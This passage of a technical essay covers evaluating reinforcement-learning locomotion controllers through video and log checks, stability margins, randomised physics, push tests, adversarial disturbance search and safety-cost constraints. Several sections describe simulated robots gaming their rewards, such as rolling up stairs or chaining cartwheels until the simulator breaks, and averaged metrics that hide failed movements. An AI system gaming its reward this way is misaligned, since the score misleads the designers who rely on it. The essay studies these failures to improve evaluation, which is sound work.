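*Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018) includes a video of a HalfCheetah that moves forward while lying on its back. It can keep earning points that way because its reward formula does not depend on posture.

Irpan guesses at how training produced this behavior. Early random commands made the robot fall forward, which scored better than standing still, and soon it fell forward every time. It then learned to turn the fall into a backflip with one large burst of force, which earned slightly more reward. Once it reliably landed on its back, learning to push itself along from there was probably easier than learning to get up and run.

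The video is part of a broader argument about *reward hacking*, which usually means earning a high reward through behaviour that defeats the reward's purpose. Irpan uses the term only for a clever solution that scores higher than the intended one, and thinks such solutions are the exception. Much more often, in Irpan's view, the learning method explores too little and settles for the first behaviour that works, missing a better one.

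The upside-down HalfCheetah probably fits that description. Irpan gives no score for it, but scoring 11,500 on this task requires an average speed of at least 11.5 metres per second, which a robot pushing itself along on its back seems unlikely to reach. The missing posture term still mattered, because a fall rule like Hopper's would have ended the episode before the robot could learn to travel upside down.

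### Better motion with a higher score

HumanoidBench is a suite of 27 tasks for a simulated model of the Unitree H1, a commercial humanoid. In *MuJoCo MPC for Humanoid Control*, Meser, Bhatt and colleagues (2024) tried three of the tasks (standing, walking and pushing a box) using model predictive control, which needs no training. At every step, a planner uses the simulator to look for the best commands over a short period ahead. The robot carries out the first command, and the planner starts again from the new position.

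Meser and colleagues ran the planner once with the benchmark's own reward and once with extra terms. These favoured a high head, a pelvis well above the feet, a centre of mass that moved slowly and stayed between the feet, a normal posture, the right heading and gentle commands. Other terms measured the distances between the hands, the box and its target. They scored both versions with the benchmark's original formula.

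The version with extra terms scored higher on all three tasks, and higher than the published results of four learning methods. It also moved better. In the standing task, its average squared joint velocity, a measure of how much the joints move, was 0.01, compared with 1.49 with the benchmark reward alone. In the box task, the benchmark reward favoured getting the box to its target as fast as possible, and the robot ended up in postures it could not recover from.

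Optimising a different reward gave a better score on the original benchmark reward, probably because the planner looked only 0.35 seconds ahead for standing and walking. A robot that has begun to topple can take longer than that to fall, so the benchmark reward may hardly change within the planning period. The centre of mass starts to leave the area between the feet much earlier, and the extra terms penalise that while there is still time to correct it.

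The unrealistic motion therefore did not earn the highest possible benchmark reward. A short-sighted search had missed a better solution, much as a learning method can get stuck in a local optimum. In this case, the terms for posture and smoothness improved both the score and the quality of the motion.

The standard walking episode stops after 2 seconds, which hid part of the problem. In that time, the version with the benchmark reward alone collected a fairly high total. When Meser and colleagues let the walk continue, that version's median reward per step dropped almost to zero, while the version with extra terms stayed at the maximum of 1.

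These results cover 3 of the 27 tasks, with six runs of each version. The planner used the exact simulator as its model and took about 25 minutes on a laptop to compute 8 seconds of walking. A controller that learns by trial and error may benefit more or less from the extra terms than the planner did.

### When the strange motion scores higher

In other cases, the intended motion was also tested and scored lower. *Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers* (2024) compared two methods, TD-MPC2 and Puppeteer, on a simulated humanoid with 56 controllable joints. TD-MPC2 learns a model of the robot and plans with it, guided only by the task reward. Puppeteer first learns to imitate 836 recordings of human movement, then learns which movements to use for the task.

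On the stairs task, the reward was proportional to forward speed. Puppeteer walked up the stairs, while TD-MPC2 learned to "roll" up them and earned a higher return. This is reward hacking even in Irpan's narrow sense. An episode was supposed to end when anything other than a foot touched the floor, so the first thing to check is whether the software counts a stair as floor.

On the other tasks the two methods had similar returns, but people saw a difference in how naturally they moved. In a study where 46 participants compared pairs of short clips, nobody rated TD-MPC2's motion as more natural, and 4 per cent of responses rated the two as equal.

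HalfCheetah provides a more extreme case. *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning* (Lambert, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes experiments from a longer paper, *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Rajan and colleagues, 2021). A program tuned the settings of an existing learning method called PETS, in some experiments during training. With enough tuning, the robot learned to turn a stumble into a cartwheel. It then chained cartwheels to build up much more speed than it could otherwise reach, until the simulation broke down. The simulator then logged a warning that an acceleration had become infinite, undefined or huge, 40.42 seconds into the run in the example given.

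Two of the explanations apply here. While the simulation is working, cartwheels earn more than running because the formula has no posture term. Once the accelerations overflow, the simulator is no longer calculating a possible motion, so any speed it outputs is meaningless. The warning in the log shows when this happens, which an average return would not.

### Controllers trained in a learned simulator

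Researchers now sometimes replace the physics simulator with a neural network that predicts a robot's next state from its recent states and commands. The controller then trains entirely on predicted motion. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) examines a published system of this kind for the four-legged robot ANYmal D. Singh built a separate physics model in MuJoCo to test the controllers it produced.

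The published simulator could produce controllers that walked in the physics model, but every simulator that Singh trained from scratch produced controllers that fell or stood still. One possible reason is that a learned simulator uses a second network to predict falls, and that network learns from recorded motion. The recording available to Singh contained 10,000 time steps of trotting on flat ground and no falls. A network trained without examples of falls may well fail to predict one, and then the controller keeps collecting reward for a motion that would make a real robot fall.

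Singh retrained the published simulator on new data to make 18 variants, all of which predicted the robot's motion better than the original, both one and eight steps ahead. Controllers trained in 13 of them still failed. The tests show that the controllers' success depended on the simulator they were trained in. Because the tests used Singh's own physics model and no hardware, they don't show how the controllers would do on a real ANYmal.

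Singh's measure of success would be useful for ordinary benchmarks too. Each step scores between 0 and 1 for how closely the robot keeps to the commanded speed and turning rate, and every step after a fall scores zero. The controller released with the original system scores 0.942, and a robot that stands still scores 0.069.

### Is reward hacking the exception?

Irpan's claim holds up well for the HumanoidBench planner and for the Humanoids that hopped and swirled, because better motions scored higher in both cases. It fails for the stairs and the cartwheels. The twisted-waist humanoid in Bora's study is another counterexample, because it also fell less often than the corrected version.

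Counting these cases wouldn't show how common each kind is, because people tend to publish the striking ones. The 100-seed experiment is better evidence of frequency, but its success rates don't distinguish seeds that were stuck from those that were slow.

The strength of the optimisation probably matters more. The cartwheels appeared only after extensive tuning of a method that normally produced running, and TD-MPC2 was among the strongest methods available for such robots. Bora also cites a 2022 study by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, which found that more capable learning systems exploit faulty rewards more, sometimes with an abrupt change in behaviour. Irpan was writing about methods that often failed to learn anything useful, and poor local optima were plausibly their main problem. With the stronger methods available today, however, omissions in the reward are likely to matter more often.

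### A small average error and a missed leg lift

A logged quantity can be misleading even when nothing is wrong with the return. Bora wanted the simulated humanoid to lift one leg by following a prepared motion. The training program raised the height of the lift in stages, whenever the error between the target and actual joint angles, averaged over ten joints and the whole motion, was below 0.25 radians.

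The logged error was 0.06 to 0.07 radians, or about 4 degrees. The program raised the target seven times, as fast as its rules allowed. Meanwhile, the hip that was supposed to lift the leg missed its target by 59 degrees, and the robot kept both feet on the ground.

The averaging explains how this can happen. Suppose the hip misses by 59 degrees, or 1.03 radians, for 30 per cent of the motion. Its contribution to an average over ten joints is

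$$\frac{0.3\times 1.03}{10}\approx 0.03\ \text{radians}.$$

Small errors in the other joints can account for the rest. If they add 0.035 radians to the average, the hip would have to be off by about 7 radians, more than a full turn, to bring the average up to 0.25. So no error a hip can physically make would have stopped the program from raising the target. A rule against falling would not have helped either, because a robot that keeps both feet on the ground is unlikely to fall.

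To fix this, Bora uses the largest error at any moment in any joint the motion moves. It also checks the result directly by requiring the lifted foot to reach a minimum height and carry less than 1 newton of force for part of the motion.

### Foot lifts produced by noise

Another measurement in the same experiment seemed to show that the robot was lifting its foot. During training, the program adds random noise to the motor commands so that the controller tries new movements. With this noise, the foot reached 61 to 69 per cent of its target height. When Bora ran the controller without the noise, it never lifted the foot.

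The noise was about 40 degrees at the ankle, compared with 6 at the hip. It tipped the foot onto its toe, which raised the foot's centre of mass and registered as height. The foot was still carrying about 360 newtons, more than half the weight of the 69-kilogram robot. Averaging over more training runs would have made the figure more precise without correcting this error. Counting height only when the foot carries less than 1 newton removes it.

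The underlying fault was in the prepared motion. In the lifted pose, the robot's centre of mass was 21 centimetres to the side of the supporting foot, so no controller could have held the pose without falling. Bora tried seven changes to the reward, the starting conditions and the exploration. Each improved its target quantity, but none produced a lift.

This case doesn't fit any row of the table at the start of the section, because the task was impossible. Keeping both feet down was about as close as the robot could get to the target without falling. Tilting the supporting leg by 20 degrees brought the centre of mass to within 2 centimetres of where it had to be, and replaying the corrected motion was then enough to keep the foot off the ground throughout. It helps to check that the robot can physically do the task before blaming the reward or the learning method for a missing skill.

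### What to inspect in video and logs

A video of the best episode shows what a controller can do when things go well. It is more useful to watch a high-scoring, a middling and a low-scoring episode from every training run, with exploration noise switched off. At least one should run well past the usual time limit, because the HumanoidBench walker looked far better in its first 2 seconds than later.

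Contacts deserve the closest look. The log should record every body part that touches the ground, the force on each foot, and how fast a foot moves sideways while it carries weight. The rewards used to train recent robots suggest which faults to expect. *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding* (2025) penalises humanoids for sliding their feet and standing with their legs too far apart, and has another term to keep the soles level. It also rewards the time each foot spends in the air, so that the robot steps instead of shuffling. That reward applies only while the foot is below half a metre, presumably so that the robot cannot collect it by holding a leg high.

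Some faults are too brief to see. A joint may hit its limit for a single time step, which at 50 commands per second lasts 20 milliseconds, less than one frame of video at 30 frames per second. The log should therefore record how many times each joint reached a limit and what share of the episode it spent there. A joint angle that never changes is also suspicious, as Bora's twisted waist showed.

The designer should record peak errors as well as averages, with the joint and time of each peak. They can then go to that moment in the video and see whether the robot stumbled briefly or skipped the movement. For any gait that looks implausibly fast or violent, it also makes sense to search the log for simulator warnings, measure how far the feet sink into the floor, and rerun the controller with half the physics time step while sending commands at the same rate. If the gait changes a great deal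 in the rerun, the original simulation was too coarse to support the score.

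## Testing whether the controller survives disturbances and model errors

Video and logs show how a controller behaves in the simulator where it was trained. A designer also needs to know how robust the controller is, and the return gives little information about that. In an example from control theory, a controller with the best possible score can fail if a motor is slightly more than 1 per cent stronger than in the model.

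### The best score with almost no margin

Engineers measure robustness with *stability margins*, the largest errors in gain or timing that a feedback loop can have before it becomes unstable. A motor that delivers 10 per cent more torque than the model predicts has a gain of 1.1 times the nominal value. Engineers usually express timing errors as a phase angle, where a lag of 60 degrees is a sixth of a cycle.

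LQR, the linear controller from the first section, tolerates large model errors if it can measure the whole state. Suppose the machine's true response is $1+\delta$ times the modelled one, where $\delta$ is a complex number that may vary with frequency. MIT's lecture notes *LQR and Robustness to Modeling Errors* (2026) show that, with positive weights on the state and the command, the loop stays stable as long as the real part of $\delta$ is at least $-\tfrac12$. The motor can therefore be half as strong as modelled, or any amount stronger, or the response can lag by 60 degrees. This guarantee applies to controllers that act continuously, but the first section's cart acts in steps. With $K=\tfrac12$ and a motor $m$ times as strong as modelled, the cart follows $x_{t+1}=(1-\tfrac m2)x_t$, which is stable only until $m$ reaches 4.

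Real sensors are noisy and usually measure only part of the state. The standard extension of LQR, LQG (G for Gaussian noise), adds an estimator that infers the state from past measurements and commands. The combination has the lowest possible average cost, and theorists in the early 1970s had high hopes for it.

*Editorial*, Safonov and Fan's (1997) introduction to a journal issue on stability margins, describes what happened when engineers tried LQG control on realistic problems. In a classified study, an LQG controller for a Trident submarine made the vessel surface unexpectedly in simulations of moderately rough seas. A study of the F-8C Crusader aircraft also had disappointing results. Safonov and Fan blame inadequate attention to stability margins. Outsiders can't check that diagnosis for the submarine, because it relies on later comments by Michael Athans, a consultant on the classified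 study.

In 1978, John Doyle showed that LQG has no guaranteed margins at all. The example has two state variables, one command and one measurement:

$$\dot x_1=x_1+x_2+w,\qquad \dot x_2=x_2+u+w,\qquad y=x_1+v.$$

Here $w$ is a random disturbance of intensity $\sigma$ and $v$ is measurement noise of intensity 1. The cost is the long-run average of $q(x_1+x_2)^2+u^2$. The optimal controller keeps running estimates $\hat x_1$ and $\hat x_2$, corrects both by $d\,(y-\hat x_1)$, and sends the command $u=-f(\hat x_1+\hat x_2)$, with

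$$f=2+\sqrt{4+q},\qquad d=2+\sqrt{4+\sigma}.$$

Now suppose that the real motor is $m$ times as strong as the model assumes, while the estimator still uses the model. Whether the combined system is stable depends on a fourth-degree polynomial, all of whose coefficients must be positive. Only two of them contain $m$, and they give the conditions

$$d+f-4+2(m-1)df>0,\qquad 1+(1-m)df>0,$$

or, rearranged,

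$$1-\frac{d+f-4}{2df}\;<\;m\;<\;1+\frac{1}{df}.$$

For $q=\sigma=60$, both $f$ and $d$ are 10, and $m$ must lie between 0.92 and 1.01. These bounds are necessary but not sufficient, and the full stability test raises the lower limit to about 0.93. If the controller could measure both state variables, the same weights would give a loop stable for every $m$ above 0.2. The estimator causes the difference because its prediction of each command's effect is wrong whenever $m$ is not 1. The upper margin shrinks towards zero as $q$ and $\sigma$ grow, and is about 0.01% when both are 10,000.

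The controller can also fail slowly. With a motor 5 per cent too strong, the error doubles about every six seconds, so a short episode might not reveal the failure. *React to Surprises* (2025) trained neural controllers on Doyle's problem using short runs. Longer tests revealed instability in controllers without a built-in stability guarantee.

Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, applied reinforcement learning to a version of the example with 0.1-second time steps. Their program adjusted the four numbers that define a controller to increase its reward, repeating the search from 30,000 random starting points. The best controller it found had a total penalty about 8 per cent above the theoretical minimum. It was stable for gains between 0.963 and 1.011, while the optimal controller was stable only between 0.980 and 1.0007. The learned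 controller was slightly more robust because it performed the task less well, but both were far too fragile to use.

Venkataraman and Seiler found that increasing the disturbance $w$ during training shrinks the margins further. That noise is independent of the controller's commands, whereas an error in motor strength multiplies every command and then returns through the sensors. They therefore multiplied the commands in training by a random factor between $1-b$ and $1+b$, with $b$ up to 0.4. A larger $b$ gave wider margins but lower reward, so the designer could choose how much reward to give up for robustness.

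Fragile problems can also take more data to learn. In *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026) proved a lower bound on the excess cost of any controller learned from a fixed set of recordings. They used variants of Doyle's example to show when fragility means that learning needs a lot of data.

### Does this apply to walking robots?

In *At least it's an ethos?*, a blog post accompanying a graduate course, Recht (2026) calls LQR's gain margins "a bit of a mathematical illusion" because they disappear once the measurements are uncertain. But most locomotion benchmarks give the controller exact positions and velocities, so it has nothing important to estimate and the mechanism in Doyle's example is absent.

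That is less reassuring about a real robot than about the benchmark. The LQR guarantee doesn't extend to a neural network that controls a nonlinear walker under a non-quadratic reward. Sensors on real machines also rarely measure every state variable. In MIT's teaching laboratory, the magnetic levitation experiment measures two of three state variables, and the propeller arm experiment measures only the arm's angle. A controller that tolerates a 20 per cent error in motor strength with perfect measurements may tolerate much less with real sensors.

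Replacing the extreme weights with moderate ones doesn't help much in Doyle's example. Both $f$ and $d$ are always above 4, so the tolerance for a stronger motor is always below 6.25 per cent, and for a weaker one below 12.5 per cent. The structure of the noise matters more than the weights, because the same disturbance hits both state variables equally.

Suppose instead that the disturbance enters only through the motor, and set $q=1$. With $\sigma=1$, the loop still tolerates a motor only 8 per cent stronger than modelled. If the designer assumes $\sigma=1{,}000{,}000$ when calculating the estimator, the motor can be six times as strong as modelled. Engineers call this *loop transfer recovery*, and Venkataraman and Seiler list it among the standard remedies. It makes the estimator worse for the actual noise, so the average cost rises.

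This objection is partly right, since a designer can usually avoid extreme fragility. But they have to check for it and accept a slightly worse score, and nothing makes a learning method do either if it uses only the score. Doyle advised testing the margins of every design. A neural controller for a walking robot has no fourth-degree polynomial to check, so its designer has to test the margins by experiment.

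### Changed mass and friction

The easiest test is to change one physical quantity in the simulator and rerun a trained controller without further training. *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) multiplies the robot's body mass by a factor, because adding a fixed number of kilograms would be a proportionally larger change for a light robot than for a heavy one. *ODRL* (2024), a benchmark for moving controllers between simulators with different physics, sets friction to 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 5 times its original value.

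In *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026) tested Hopper controllers from five random seeds, averaging 20 episodes for each seed. They changed friction and torso mass separately, then together. They took these two quantities from an earlier study to avoid picking ones that favoured their own method.

Testing both together matters because separate tolerances can be misleading. Recht (2026), in *Structured Uncertainties*, gives an example in which a system with two control loops tolerates an error of 2 or of only 0.004, depending on the kind of error. The following matrix, which describes how the loops respond to errors, gives the same numbers:

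$$T=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12 & 250\\ 0 & \tfrac12\end{pmatrix}.$$

The system fails when the determinant of $I+\Delta T$ is zero, where $\Delta$ describes the error. If both loops have the same error $\delta$, the determinant is $(1+\delta/2)^2$, which is zero only at $\delta=-2$. If the error instead feeds a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the first loop's signal into the second, the determinant is $1+250\varepsilon$, which is zero at $\varepsilon=-0.004$.

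A walking robot with a heavier torso may need more sideways force from its feet, while a slippery floor provides less. Testing five torso masses at each of five friction levels makes 25 combinations, which a simulator can run quickly. The designer should record the share of runs that end in a fall as well as the return, because a robot that stands still can score as much as one that runs and then falls.

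### Training under randomised physics

The usual way to make a controller pass such tests is to train it under many versions of the physics. The simulator draws a new mass, friction and motor strength for each episode, a method that robotics researchers call *domain randomisation*. If $J(\pi,p)$ is the expected return of controller $\pi$ under physics $p$, this training aims for

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{p\sim D}\big[J(\pi,p)\big],$$

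where $D$ is the distribution of the random draws. The worst-case alternative is

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{p\in P}\ J(\pi,p),$$

where $P$ is the set of conditions that the robot has to handle. If training maximises the average, a controller that falls on every icy floor can beat a slower one that copes with all floors, provided that ice is rare in the draws.

Recht (2026), in *Reticulating Splines*, asks what the right distribution of friction coefficients is. There may be no good answer, because the share of icy floors depends on where the robot's owner lives. Worst-case training requires the designer to state only a range, but Recht notes that people dislike the cautious controllers it produces.

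Herremans and colleagues tried to get some of the benefit without retraining. At each step, their program plans ahead using a learned model of the robot. It shifts every predicted state, within a fixed radius, in the direction that looks worst for the robot. In all their tests, this reduced the performance lost when the physics changed. On Hopper with a changed torso mass, a larger radius helped up to a point, but performance dropped when they increased it from 0.075 to 0.12.

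A controller trained with random masses between 80 and 120 per cent of the original has already been trained for any test within that range, so the test should extend beyond it. *ADAPT* (2026), for example, trained a humanoid with pulling forces of up to 40 newtons and tested it with forces of up to 60.

### Delay and sensor noise

A controller can tolerate large errors in strength and still fail because of a short delay. In Doyle's example with full measurement and $q=60$, the loop is stable for any motor strength above 0.2 times the nominal value. It has a phase margin of 78 degrees, or 1.37 radians. The signals that matter most oscillate at 9.9 radians per second, so the largest tolerable delay is

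$$\frac{1.37}{9.9}\approx 0.14\ \text{seconds}.$$

Raising $q$ to 1,000 makes the controller faster and increases its phase margin, but cuts the tolerable delay to 0.045 seconds. A learning method that optimizes for speed may also reduce the tolerable delay.

Simulated runners can perform much worse with delay, even when they train with it. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Strongly Delayed Feedback Through Auxiliary Short Delays* (2024) compares several methods on delays of 5, 25 and 50 time steps. On HalfCheetah, where 5 steps last a quarter of a second, a version of soft actor-critic, the standard method, reached 35 per cent of its delay-free performance with a 5-step delay and 4 per cent with a 25-step delay. BPQL, which was designed for delays, reached 100 and 87 per cent at those delays. The task was therefore still possible, and much of the loss came from the learning method.

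*Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (2025) made the delay vary at random. Soft actor-critic then scored 494 on Humanoid. The robot earns about 5 points per step for staying up, so it fell after roughly 100 steps, or 1.5 seconds. The best method, ACDA, scored 3,726. That is a large improvement, but a Humanoid would earn more by standing still for a whole episode, so the return alone doesn't show whether the robot walked.

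Memory may help a controller tolerate delayed sensor readings. *Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware* (2026) delayed the joint readings of two four-legged robot controllers by up to 320 milliseconds beyond the delay used in training. The controller with memory kept commanding a steady 5.3 steps per second, while the one without memory gave erratic commands for much smaller movements. But both controllers received recorded readings, so their commands had no effect on the robot's motion, and the test can't show whether the robot would have fallen under either one.

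The common test for sensor noise adds an independent random error to every reading at every step. *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* does this and tests noise on the commands separately. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025) is a benchmark that can disturb readings, commands, rewards and physics. How much noise harms performance can depend heavily on training. In *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025), a biped trained without deliberately harmful disturbances succeeded in only 12 per cent of runs at the highest level of command noise.

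Independent sensor errors are an easy test in one respect, because they average out. If each tilt reading is off by about 3 degrees at random, the average of 25 readings is off by about 0.6 degrees. But a real sensor that drifts can be off by 3 degrees in the same direction for all 25, and averaging doesn't reduce that error. A realistic test should include errors that change slowly as well as errors that change with each reading.

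### Pushing a robot the same way twice

Researchers have long tested legged robots by pushing them by hand or kicking them, but nobody can repeat the same kick on another robot. In *Towards Standardized Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robot Locomotion with Linear Impactor*, Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2023) used a machine from injury research that drives a 6.4-kilogram ram with compressed air. Between 1.5 and 4.4 metres per second, the ram stayed within 0.1 metres per second of its expected speed.

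Researchers hit Digit, a commercial humanoid robot, from the front while it walked in place, and compared three controllers over 36 impacts. The best controller withstood a hit from a ram with a momentum of 26.4 kilogram-metres per second, about the same as an average straight punch from an Olympic boxer. Harder hits did not always lead to worse outcomes.

van Marum, Shrestha and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reward Design and Evaluation for Robust Humanoid Standing and Walking*, built a cheaper device. A falling weight pulls on a rope attached to Digit 1.22 metres above the ground, and a magnet disconnects it after a set time. They used forces from 79 to 214 newtons lasting 200 to 500 milliseconds, with Digit standing. For each combination they ran five trials, stopping at the first fall to protect the robot.

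Their first controller did well on many pushes from the front and back but failed completely on the strongest backward one. Its sideways results were uneven, and it sometimes survived a stronger push but fell to a weaker one. The training pushes probably explain much of this. They had forces of 200 to 800 newtons but lasted only 20 milliseconds, and the effect of a push on the robot's momentum is force times duration:

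| | Force | Duration | Impulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training pushes | 200 to 800 N | 20 ms | 4 to 16 N·s |
| Physical test | 79 to 214 N | 200 to 500 ms | 16 to 107 N·s |
| Revised training pushes | 20 to 200 N | 200 to 500 ms | 4 to 100 N·s |

The strongest single push in training had about the same impulse as the weakest in the test. Van Marum and colleagues retrained the controller with the same reward but with longer pushes and a change in how often the commands varied, and it passed every test. Because they had matched the new training to the test, this is weaker evidence that the controller would survive other disturbances, such as a trip. There were also only five trials, and a controller that falls a third of the time would pass all five about 13 per cent of the time.

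The physical tests also revealed model errors. When the original learned controller was told to walk at 1 metre per second, it walked slightly slower than that in simulation but at 1.13 metres per second on the real robot.

A common standard may eventually replace these separate designs. The standards body ASTM is drafting a push-over test for legged robots. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) describes a test that follows the draft, in which a 500-gram steel ball swings into a standing Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot. The ball always falls from the same height, but the robot's posture varies slightly, so the ball hits it in slightly different places.

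### How a push test can mislead

Pushing thousands of simulated robots in exactly the same way can give misleading results. Bora reset all the simulated humanoids together, let them walk for a fixed time and then pushed them at the same moment. A push that suddenly changed the body's speed by 0.5 metres per second from one side made 88 per cent of them fall, while a push of 2.0 metres per second from the same side made only 50 per cent fall.

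The cause was the timing. Walking repeats itself, and a push to the left is easier to survive if the left foot is about to land than if the robot is balanced on its right leg. Since all the robots had started together, the push caught them all at the same phase of the step. Write $p(m\mid\phi)$ for the chance that a push of size $m$ at phase $\phi$ causes a fall. The designer wants the average over the whole step cycle of length $P$,

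$$\bar p(m)=\frac1P\int_0^P p(m\mid\phi)\,d\phi,$$

but the synchronised test measures $p(m\mid\phi_0)$ for a single phase $\phi_0$. Suppose that a push causes a fall 80 per cent of the time during one quarter of the cycle and 10 per cent of the time during the rest. The average is 27.5 per cent, but a synchronised test would give either 80 or 10. Using more robots makes that wrong figure more precise.

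Bora fixed this by drawing a separate push time for each robot from a one-second window, which is longer than one step cycle. The fall rates, pooled over four directions, then rose with the size of the push:

| Change in speed | Robots that fell while walking at 0.6 m/s | Robots that fell while standing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 3% | 10% |
| 1.0 m/s | 27% | 38% |
| 1.5 m/s | 35% | 44% |
| 2.0 m/s | 47% | 62% |

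An apparent difference between left and right also disappeared. Judging from the percentages, each cell probably had 128 robots, 32 for each direction. If so, the rise from 27 to 35 per cent could be chance, but the overall trend could not. All the training pushes were in the 0.5 range, and the fall rate rises steeply just beyond it.

A stronger push may cause fewer falls for reasons other than synchronised timing. Van Marum and colleagues saw this reversal on a standing robot, which has no step cycle, and Weng and colleagues saw it on a walking one. A hard push may trigger a quick recovery step that a gentle one does not. A designer who still sees the reversal after randomising the timing should treat it as a real weakness. Weng and colleagues argue for varied timing for a different reason: testing every robot at one chosen phase of its walk would be unfair.

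Bora found another error in how the program summarised the results. It reported the largest push that caused no falls in at least one direction, so the summary did not show that 38 per cent of the robots fell when the same push came from another direction. Suppose a robot survives pushes of up to 2.0 metres per second from the front, 1.5 from behind, 1.5 from the left and 0.5 from the right. The program would report 2.0, but the robot can survive a push from any side only up to the minimum, 0.5. The average, 1.4, would also overstate that limit. Where a stronger push can be easier to survive than a weaker one, the designer also has to check that the robot survives every push below the reported limit.

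Published results often average over directions. *ADP* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the impulse that a humanoid survives in 80 per cent of trials, which is a useful and clearly defined threshold, but it averages recovery time over directions. *ADAPT* shows results for each direction separately, so a weak side is visible.

### Searching for the worst case

Random pushes rarely find a weakness that depends on a precise sequence. If a robot falls only after one specific sequence of ten pushes, each in one of four directions, random pushes will produce that sequence about once in a million attempts. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead trained a second neural network, the adversary, to make a robot fall.

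Shi and colleagues first tested a simple controller for the four-legged robot ANYmal, walking on flat ground in simulation. They used four standard tests: a constant push, random pushes every two seconds, full-strength pushes in random directions, and single short impacts. None caused a fall in 1,000 trials. The adversary, with the same limit of 100 newtons along each horizontal axis, made the robot fall every time.

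Shi and colleagues tried training an adversary by rewarding it for lowering the controller's reward, but this failed. The controller's reward consists mostly of terms for matching the commanded speed, lifting the feet and using little torque, so the adversary learned to make the robot walk badly. A fall ends the episode, and the penalties stop. For instance, if bad walking earns −0.5 per step, another 500 steps lower the total by 250, while a fall prevents that further loss. An adversary that minimises the reward would therefore keep the robot on its feet.

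The adversary made the robot fall when its score included a penalty for every step the robot stayed up and smaller rewards for tilting the robot, shaking it and pushing its joints past their torque limits. Without the penalty, the adversary failed. Removing the tilt and shake terms, or the torque term, only slowed training. The choice of score matters as much for the adversary as for the controller, and a benchmark return is a poor guide to the worst physical failure.

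The second target was a much stronger controller, used by the winning team in a competition for robots in underground tunnels. The adversary could change the speed commands by up to 0.5 metres per second, add up to 3 degrees of error to the measured tilt and apply up to 15 newtons to the feet. Shi and colleagues also limited how quickly the disturbances could change, so that they would resemble real drift. None of the three disturbances alone could make the robot fall, but any two together could, so testing them one at a time would have missed the problem.

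Shi and colleagues confirmed part of this on a real ANYmal, using only the commands and the tilt error. As in simulation, the robot lost its balance when the tilt error could reach 3 degrees but not when they limited it to 2. They also measured errors of nearly 3 degrees in the robot's own tilt estimate on flat indoor ground, so errors of this size occur in practice.

People were much worse than the adversary at finding the weaknesses. Shi and colleagues invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to attack the simple controller with joysticks for five minutes each, and three succeeded. Those three needed 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds on average to make the robot fall. The adversary, slowed to human speed and without access to joint readings, needed 1.4 seconds.

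These results show that a harmful sequence exists, but not how often one would occur. An adversary times its disturbances to the robot's state, while the bumps in an uneven floor are not timed to make it fall. A robot might work for years without encountering such a sequence, so the designer also needs the fall rate under random disturbances. Shi and colleagues suggest measuring robustness by reducing the adversary's force limit until the robot stops falling and recording the smallest limit that still causes a fall. By this measure, a controller trained with random pushes was more robust than one trained without them, but an adversary could still make it fall with forces no larger than those the controller had experienced in training.

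Shi and colleagues improved the competition controller further by replacing the random disturbances with the adversary in 5 per cent of the training. A newly trained adversary then failed to make the robot fall, even with tilt errors of up to 5 degrees, and the average speed error changed by less than 0.01 metres per second. Such a large gain in robustness with so little change in speed error suggests that the original training had missed these sequences, since Venkataraman and Seiler's example shows that robustness can require a much larger loss of performance.

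However, a failed search doesn't prove the controller is safe. In an earlier experiment with the simple controller, Shi and colleagues allowed sideways pushes in only one direction and retrained the controller against them. They then trained a new adversary that could push both ways, and it made the robot fall again, mostly with pushes from the side the retraining had left out.

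## Checking safety limits separately from the reward

A robot that survives every push may still force its knees past their limits or run faster than is safe near people. Even if the reward includes a penalty for these violations, the return doesn't show how often they happened. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning therefore count them separately. At each time step the simulator outputs a reward and a *cost*, which is usually 1 if the robot is breaking a safety limit and 0 if it isn't. This cost covers only safety, unlike the cost in LQR, which combines everything the designer wants to keep small.

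### Adjusting the price of a violation

The designer chooses a limit $d$ and looks for the controller that solves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r_t\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t c_t\right]\le d,$$

where $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and cost at step $t$. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed constraints of this kind as the standard way to state safety requirements. They set $d$ to 25 for episodes of 1,000 steps, so a controller may spend an average of 2.5 per cent of its time in violation. They rank any controller that exceeds the limit below every controller that meets it, whatever their returns.

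The alternative to a separate limit is a fixed penalty in the reward. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement accompanying the paper, compares this to fining a self-driving car for each collision. If the car earns enough per trip, reckless driving is profitable despite the fines. With a limit, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and the training program adjusts the fine until the car meets it. Ray and colleagues add that nobody can check before training what collision rate a given fine will produce. Too small a fine leads to unsafe behaviour, and too large a fine may prevent the controller from learning anything.

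The program treats the fine as a number $\lambda$, called the *multiplier*, and trains the controller on $r_t-\lambda c_t$. After each round of training, it compares the recent average cost per episode, $C$, with the limit:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(C-d)\big).$$

The number $\eta$ sets how quickly the price changes.

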